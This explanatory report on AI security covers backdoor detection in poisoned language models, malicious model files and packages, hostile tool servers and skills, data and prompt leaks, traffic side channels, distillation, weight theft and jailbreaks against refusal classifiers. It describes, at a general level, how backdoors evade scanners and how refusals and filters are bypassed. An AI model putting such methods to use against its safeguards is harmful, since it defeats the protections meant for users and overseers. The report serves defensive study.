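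Microsoft (2026) released research in February on a backdoor scanner that does not require advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) and the accompanying announcement describe the three regularities the scanner uses. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so text sampled from the model may contain the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the input, and the output becomes unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string.

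Microsoft tried the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and produced few false positives. It works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code. It also needs the model's weights, so a customer who uses a closed model over the internet cannot run it.

Later tests by other researchers were less encouraging. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran a released scanner that matches the description of Microsoft's. The scanner found two of four backdoors with an explicit trigger. It found none in 18 models where a whole type of task, such as writing verse, set off the planted behaviour, because there was no trigger phrase to reconstruct. Memorisation can also be a weak clue. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*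 (September 2026), only one of 512 texts sampled from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues developed a method that compares a fine-tuned model with the original and looks for content that only the fine-tuned one keeps repeating. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones. In many of the models it missed, the attack had barely worked. A bigger limitation is that the tester needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When the researchers took that task off the list, the method labeled 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean.

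In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods. Methods that searched for a trigger step by step never found the planted one, and usually produced a general jailbreak instead. When the researchers tried every entry on a list of about 24,000 candidates, the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but they had put it on the list themselves, which a real tester could do only by guessing it.

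A model's weights may contain signs of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tried on, without running the model. However, the models were small, and the test failed against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to evade it. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. That advantage is smaller when the defender's test is public and the attacker controls the training, as the publisher of a downloadable model does.

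### Model files that run code

Anyone who downloads a model trusts that its publisher hasn't planted a backdoor, and may also be trusting that the file contains no malware. Microsoft treats these as separate problems. A backdoor is part of what the model has learned, while the malware is ordinary malicious code, hidden in the model file or its accompanying data, that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

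Model files can carry malicious code because many of them use pickle, a format from the Python programming language that can contain instructions as well as data. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The site's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them within a day and updated its scanner to detect such files.

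PyTorch, the software that many developers use to train and run models, has a restricted loading mode that is supposed to accept only the weights. In April 2025, its maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in this mode (CVE-2025-32434). The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6 fixed it. Users who had followed security advice to use the restricted mode were exposed until they updated.

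A more dependable solution is a file format that has no place for instructions. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. It does not protect against bugs in the program that reads the file or against the separate code that some models need to run. It also does not stop backdoors, because poisoned weights are still valid numbers. The model that Semgrep's researchers poisoned to write insecure code would be just as dangerous in a safetensors file.

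### Packages

AI applications, like other software, depend on packages of code that other programmers publish for reuse. Installing a package means trusting its authors, everyone who can publish in their name, and whoever wrote the other packages it requires. The installation can run code with the same access to files and keys as the developer installing it.

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. They had obtained a publishing credential through a flaw in the project's automated workflow. The malicious versions searched developers' computers for passwords and keys, and tried to use AI coding assistants installed there to help. The npm registry, which distributes Nx, removed the malicious versions within hours. The Nx team revoked the stolen credential and switched to a publishing system that does not rely on long-lived credentials.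 Developers who had installed the malicious versions still had to replace every secret the attackers might have copied.

### Tool servers

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Its operator can see whatever the agent sends to the server, and often holds credentials for the user's accounts. The server's descriptions of its tools also enter the model's context, so they can carry injected instructions.

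In September 2025, Koi Security reported that a tool server called postmark-mcp had begun sending its author a hidden copy of every email that passed through it. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service, but Postmark had not made it. The first 15 versions were harmless, and the copying began in the 16th. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and change any credentials they had sent by email. The package disappeared from npm, which prevented new installations but did not affect copies already running.

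In this case, the agent sent the right email to the right person, but the tool added another recipient. This didn't require fooling the model, so a test of the agent's resistance to prompt injection would have found nothing wrong.

### Skills and plugins

Skills are written instructions for how an agent should do a particular job, sometimes bundled with programs. Installing one lets a stranger instruct the agent and supply code for it to run. In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the personal agent OpenClaw, and identified 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Many included instructions for users to install malware disguised as prerequisites.

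OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, check the skills on ClawHub, while warning that this would not catch everything. A scanner can recognise known malware in an attached program, but plain English instructions are harder to judge, because a request to upload a folder may be the skill's legitimate purpose or an attempt to steal the files.

### Protections and their costs

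The usual protections each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Protection | What it helps with | What it does not cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance and filtering | Keeps text from doubtful sources out of training | Poison that looks like ordinary text, or comes from a trusted source | Loses useful text; takes work to trace sources |
| Safe file formats | Stop a weights file from carrying code | Backdoors in the weights; code supplied separately | Converting old files; some models still need custom code |
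| Signing | Shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since | A dishonest signer or a stolen key | Managing keys and deciding whose to trust |
| Pinned versions | Stop a new release from installing itself | Faults in the chosen version; changes on a remote server | Delayed security fixes |
| Reviewed registries | Remove components that reviewers recognise as harmful | New tricks, and changes made after the review | Slower publication and fewer components |

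To protect training data, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. These measures would also discard useful material, since many good technical explanations are in discussions. Some developers already use a model to rewrite training text. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

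Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned data, because a small amount can be enough for an attack. That is true if the aim is to rule out an attack, but a weaker filter still makes one harder. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the final data, a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to get 25,000 past the earlier stages.

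Signing prevents someone else from swapping a file on its way to the user, and it gives investigators a reliable starting point when something goes wrong. It doesn't show that the file is safe. A signature on the harmful version of postmark-mcp would have been valid, because the package's own author had added the harmful code. A signature on a poisoned model would likewise prove only that the file came from its publisher, who might not know about the poison.

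Pinning would have protected people who had chosen one of the 15 harmless versions of postmark-mcp, but it would have left others on PyTorch 2.5.1 with a known flaw. An organisation that pins its components therefore needs someone to review updates and install the urgent ones quickly. Pinning also does little for tools that run on a vendor's servers, because the vendor can change them without the customer installing anything. PromptArmor observed this with hundreds of connectors.

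Since nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. They recommend sandboxes, least privilege, lists of permitted commands and human approval for risky ones. A backdoored agent still has to issue its malicious command, so a rule that blocks the command works even if nobody finds the trigger.

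## What can be extracted or stolen from a deployed model?

Besides using poisoning and prompt injection to put malicious content into an AI system, attackers can extract information such as users' messages, text from the training data, the developer's instructions or the model itself. Some of these attacks begin with a hijacked agent that sends data to a stranger, but many involve no hijacking.

### Data that reaches the wrong user

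The simplest leaks come from ordinary software errors. In March 2023, a bug in the software ChatGPT used to store recent data let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. In June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, found that a fault in its new tool server could have shown one customer's data to another. Both faults were in the software around the model, so a better model would not have prevented them.

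Document search can cause a similar leak inside one organisation. Suppose a company puts its staff handbook and a confidential redundancy plan in the same searchable store. An employee asks the assistant about job security, the search finds the plan, and the software adds it to the context. As with an agent's tools, the software should apply the employee's own permissions before the search returns anything, so the plan never enters the context. The store therefore has to record who may read each document and update that record whenever somebody changes jobs.

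These stores usually hold an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a 2023 study led by John Morris at Cornell University, trained a model to turn embeddings back into words. The model recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it recovered full names from the embeddings of a set of clinical notes. The attacker in this study could query the model that had made the embeddings, and longer passages are harder to reconstruct. Still, operators should assume that anyone who steals a database of embeddings has much of the text. They should therefore give embeddings the same access rules as the documents, even though embeddings look anonymous, and delete both together.

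### Memorised training text

A model can also reproduce passages from its training data. In 2023, researchers led by Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text they had found on the web. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI before they published, and OpenAI blocked the method.

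Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data. In January 2026, researchers led by Ahmed Ahmed at Stanford University reported that a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. They got about 4% of the book from GPT-4.1. Both models are now old. A famous book is also an easy target because the web contains many copies of it and quotations from it. A private letter that appeared once would be much harder to extract, and developers can lower the risk further by removing duplicates before training.

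A stricter protection, differential privacy, adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single passage can influence the model much. Unlike filters, it comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it reduces the model's quality. When Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way, in September 2025, it said that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each training passage separately, so it is weaker for a fact that many passages repeat.

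### Hidden instructions

Users normally can't see the system prompt or the descriptions of an agent's tools, but both are in the model's context, and the model can repeat anything in its context. Users began extracting system prompts soon after chatbots became popular. In February 2023, a student got Bing Chat to reveal its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. Telling the model to keep its instructions secret makes extraction harder but not impossible. Even if the model never quotes them, a user can work out many of the rules from what it refuses.

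A leaked system prompt is a minor embarrassment for most products, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. The leak becomes serious when a developer has put a password or key in the prompt, because whoever extracts it can use the database or service without going through the model. The developer can instead keep the key in ordinary software. When the model requests a customer's record, the software adds the key as it sends the request, so the key never enters the model's context and the model can't reveal it.

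Rules that protect something belong outside the prompt for the same reason. OWASP's 2025 entry on the subject describes a hypothetical bank chatbot with a daily transfer limit written into its instructions. A customer who learns the limit might try to persuade the chatbot to exceed it. If the payment system enforces the limit, the customer gains nothing by reading it. The same applies to tool descriptions, which users can also extract.

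### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who cannot read a conversation may still be able to tell what it is about. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider, or anyone else watching the connection, can see the size and timing of each packet of data. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that these patterns are often enough to identify the topic.

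The two Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to distinguish questions about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, from ordinary questions. They tested this on 28 models from major providers. For many of them, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were right.

A high score in a balanced test can be misleading when the target is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated results for that ratio. For many models, their classifier found 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. A government looking for people who ask about a banned subject could use such a classifier, even though it would miss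 most of them. The government would have to choose the subject in advance, and it would learn the topic of a conversation but not the words.

Microsoft worked with several vendors to reduce the risk, according to its paper *Whisper Leak* (2025). OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added random filler of varying length to each piece of an answer, so that packet sizes reveal less. McDonald and Bar Or tested this defence and two others, and found that each helped but none gave complete protection. Filler uses extra bandwidth, and another of the defences, sending words in larger batches, makes answers appear less smoothly.

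*Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) collects related research, including a study of speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several words ahead and having the model check the guesses together. Correct guesses make the answer arrive in larger pieces, so the traffic pattern depends on the content. By observing the traffic, the researchers could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent with 24% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the speed-up technique, compared with 2% for random guessing. This was the case even when the model's answers varied a lot from run to run. The researchers also extracted, at more than 25 tokens a second, the contents of a confidential store that the system used for its guesses.

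### Copying through the public interface

An attacker can get the whole model by stealing its weights, or try to reproduce its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation produces only an imitation, strongest in the areas the attacker asked about, and the attacker still needs a model to train and the computers to train it on. But the attacker can do this from anywhere with an ordinary account, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it.

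The largest publicly described case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On 23 February the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The three campaigns differed greatly in size. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives the breakdown:

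| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1%. The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer using a coding agent might also reach. A per-account limit strict enough to catch much of this activity would therefore also restrict real customers, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. The attribution to the three companies rests on Anthropic's own analysis.

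Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. But it accuses the three companies of using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on access from certain regions. Those are fairly clear violations if the accusations are accurate.

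Other cases are harder to classify. A company may pay for Claude and use its answers to train a small program that sorts customer complaints. A university may publish a collection of model answers for research, which a competitor later trains on. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to build competing models, but Anthropic sees only their requests and has to infer the purpose. Critics also find AI developers' complaints about copying hypocritical, since the developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The critics have a reasonable point about fairness, but running a network of fake accounts is still not ordinary use.

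Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation, information sharing with other companies, and stricter checks on the types of account the copiers had abused most, including those for education, security research and start-ups. These checks therefore affect some of the people with the best reasons for cheap or unusual access. Some developers also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives copiers less to train on but makes it harder for customers to find out why an answer was wrong.

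Public interfaces have occasionally exposed model weights. In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer was far too little to run the models. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack.

### Who might steal the weights

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the US research organisation RAND. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights and says the report estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each. The report then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level would probably stop.

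| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
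| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The top two levels can involve the same state, but they differ in how much that state wants this particular model. The developer may not know how much it does, and this can change quickly when a model turns out to be good at something of military value.

The number of copies of the weights matters at every level. *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

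### What developers do about it

Limits on outgoing data make a model's weights slow to steal because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has two terabytes of weights. If only one megabyte a second can leave the system, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives the developer's security team time to notice. Anthropic described such limits in May 2025, when it introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The limits are easier to apply to a research system than to servers that answer millions of customers, because those servers have to send out a lot of data.

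With two-person approval, no employee can open the weights alone. A dishonest employee, or a criminal who has stolen one person's password, must then find an accomplice or steal another person's password. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they require this approval for access to sensitive model files. Hardware protection, often called confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a chip. If the chip has no flaws, the people who run the data centre cannot simply copy the weights from memory.

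In May 2025, Anthropic said its ASL-3 standard aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. The company excluded states that target it specifically with new methods, a small number of other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated or state-controlled insiders. In RAND's terms, the standard covers most of SL3's requirements, and Anthropic does not claim that it meets SL4. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still used the ASL-3 level and had a separate section on weight security.

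The August 2026 risk report also has an appendix on the subject. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that offensive hacking is not one of the four threats for which Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds, yet it drove more of the report's changes than anything else, including some in that appendix. This matters for theft because RAND's scale measures attackers partly by their skilled people and months of work, and AI agents can now supply some of both. A group that could once threaten only an SL2 system might now threaten an SL3 one without hiring anyone.

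### Two cases from October 2026

The security start-up Cathedral gave an example of this on 26 October. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier, and that it used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic under a programme that permits such tests. The agents got in through outside software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

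Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of business systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Washington Post's reporting, the agents reached some business contact details and basic user account records.

The same article adds that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. If so, the "under 12 hours" figure leaves out those failed attempts. The failure is mildly reassuring about the systems closer to the weights, although a start-up's test is weak evidence of what a state could do in a year.

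Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post. 凤凰网 reports that he thinks the researchers found a serious problem, and that Anthropic could have managed outside software better, though doing so is hard for every company.

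The other case involved a person with legitimate access to the building. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room on 30 September, identified an engineer as the person who planted it, and called the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that he was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication so far that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

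Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, since the confidential files may not have included weights or code. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the government has asked for his return to custody. No court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

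Nobody is known to have obtained weights in either case. But messages about advanced models, and conversations in an executive meeting room, may contain techniques and design know-how that a competitor wants nearly as much. A developer can lock a weights file in one place, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A spy can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because a valuable idea may fit in a sentence. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain such insights and proposes another five-level scale for protecting them.

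### What stronger security costs

The higher security levels slow research. Researchers will run fewer experiments if they cannot copy a model to another machine, install a new package without review or connect to the internet from the system that holds the weights, and if they have to wait for a second person's approval. Security also needs its own staff, specialised hardware and regular break-in tests by outsiders. Parts of it have to be built into a data centre before it opens, because rebuilding one later is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

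Restricting what employees know has a different drawback, which is that it keeps out colleagues who might spot a mistake, including a mistake about safety. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun limiting work on sensitive projects to small groups, and that staff had to check whether a colleague belonged to a project's group before discussing it in a shared office. These rules would make a hidden recorder or a dishonest employee less useful to a thief.

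Designers of the strictest protections know that developers will resist measures that slow their work too much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for reaching RAND's top security level, says that data centres need standards "productivity-optimised" for AI development. A model on an isolated system is also well protected but cannot serve the public, while a deployed model has to run on many machines and answer requests from strangers. Better design can only reduce this conflict, so SL5 is easier to imagine for a model that a developer keeps for internal use than for one it sells.

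### When the weights are public

None of this protects a model whose developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama and many Chinese developers do now. Anyone can keep a copy, so the developer cannot withdraw the model if it proves dangerous or repair every copy after finding a flaw. Anyone who runs the model can remove the filters around it and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Security before publication still matters, because a thief could otherwise get the model early or get a version the developer had decided to hold back.

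NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that publishing a model's weights makes it harder for anyone to monitor how people use it. Legal demands to take a model down may work somewhat better for a large model, because its users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which the authorities can find. But the agency also says that published weights help with confidentiality. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to the developer, so it avoids several of the leaks that come with a shared online service.

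## How are refusals bypassed, and what do the filters against it cost?

A developer that keeps its weights private can make its model refuse certain requests and strengthen those refusals whenever someone bypasses them. It usually trains the model to decline and also runs separate classifiers that can block an answer the model would otherwise give. A jailbreak that bypasses the training may not bypass the classifiers, and some of the public arguments about jailbreaks in 2026 depended on this difference.

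### Why a trained refusal can fail

Post-training changes how a model tends to respond, but it doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still be able to do so. Its refusal depends on a new request resembling the ones it learned to decline.

In 2023, researchers led by Alexander Wei at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. One is that developers also train models to be helpful and follow instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt in which those aims conflict with refusing. The other is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining, so a model may be able to follow a request in a form that refusal training didn't cover. A more capable model can follow requests in more such forms, so refusals won't necessarily improve as models do.

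Attackers can also get past a refusal by coaxing the model to continue. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic considers this a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filters would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful one unlocks only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours, so the user can work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

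The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone planning a cyberattack may need help with dozens of separate tasks. They can reuse a universal jailbreak across these tasks, but with a narrow one they have to find a new way past the safeguards for most of them, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice them.

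Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is zero regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

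A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) measured this on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one kind of attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

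### How the filters work

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checks every exchange while the model writes its answer. The probe reads internal activity that the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set it off.

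If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose, which reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight and blocks the answer if the result is too high. The probe can be oversensitive because a high score only triggers a second check. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. The second check cleared about 99% of those, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

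The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes. In the researchers' tests, a probe paired with one classifier did better than a pair of classifiers that took more compute to run.

When a filter blocks a request, the system can refuse outright or fall back to a less capable model, as Fable 5.1 does with Opus 4.8. With a fallback, the user still gets an answer, but from a model that could give an attacker less help.

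### From the 2025 filters to their successor

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for what the user wrote and another for what the model wrote. Anthropic generated training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed and forbidden, so it could change the rules and retrain the classifiers when new threats appeared. In its automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to the cost of running the model, which limited where Anthropic could use them.

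Further testing found attacks that neither classifier recognised, because the harm was apparent only when both sides of the exchange were read together. Cunningham and colleagues tried several replacements, all aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid outsiders to try to get answers to the same eight questions past each one. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

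| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The version with the probe adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23% for the 2025 design. The probe's effect on refusals is less clear. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but when the researchers rebuilt the old design with newer settings, its rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the probe.

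The evidence that the final system resists bypasses is encouraging but thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours, and no attack that got all eight answers in that much detail. However, if the final system were no better than the 2025 design, testers would still have found at most one bypass in that many attempts about 12% of the time. Paid testers are also not the strongest attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that uses a small and a larger classifier, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

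### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This figure is a hundred times the 0.05% of Cunningham and colleagues, partly because it counts sessions, which can contain many requests and need only one flag to be included. The filters also covered far more subjects. The rest of the difference arose because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, and made that margin larger than in any earlier launch. Only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. The company reasoned that stricter filters would let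 it release the model's other abilities sooner.

Fable 5's filters held up well in testing before launch. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. One external partner tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. That result matters a good deal because a well-funded attacker would have more time. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

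The safeguards had drawbacks besides blocked requests. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses cannot accept this for confidential data. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, and let eligible customers use the model without retention until the system was ready.

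### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Misuse is rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags are harmless. As an invented example, suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would stop 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

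The developer then tightens the filter until it catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it now stops nine more dangerous requests and about 90,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

If a share p of requests is dangerous, a filter might catch a share t of those and wrongly flag a share f of the rest. The share of flags that are correct is then pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), which is roughly pt / f when p is very small. Halving the false positive rate f then nearly doubles the share of correct flags, while raising t from 90% to 100% increases it by only about a ninth. This is why developers put so much work into a second check on flagged requests.

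A filter can be worthwhile even if most of its flags are wrong. If each interruption in the example wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, stopping one more dangerous request costs $10,000. That would be well worth paying if the answer could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they could find the same answer with a search engine. Falling back to a weaker model lowers the cost, since many users will be satisfied with its answer.

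Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't separate harmful sessions from harmless ones, so it doesn't show how good the trade-off was for Fable 5. Attempts at serious harm very likely occurred in far fewer than 5% of sessions.

### Two disputed jailbreaks

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny said they had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that overcoming the model's own refusals does not switch off the classifiers.

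Anthropic has a fair point about the classifiers, which are the main protection against the worst misuse. But its definition of a true jailbreak requires meaningful help with high-risk activities, which excludes much of what people usually call a jailbreak. Someone can use a model's advice to manipulate a vulnerable person without defeating a bioweapons classifier. Trained refusals matter much more for subjects that the new classifiers do not cover, and the company concedes that users can wear these refusals down.

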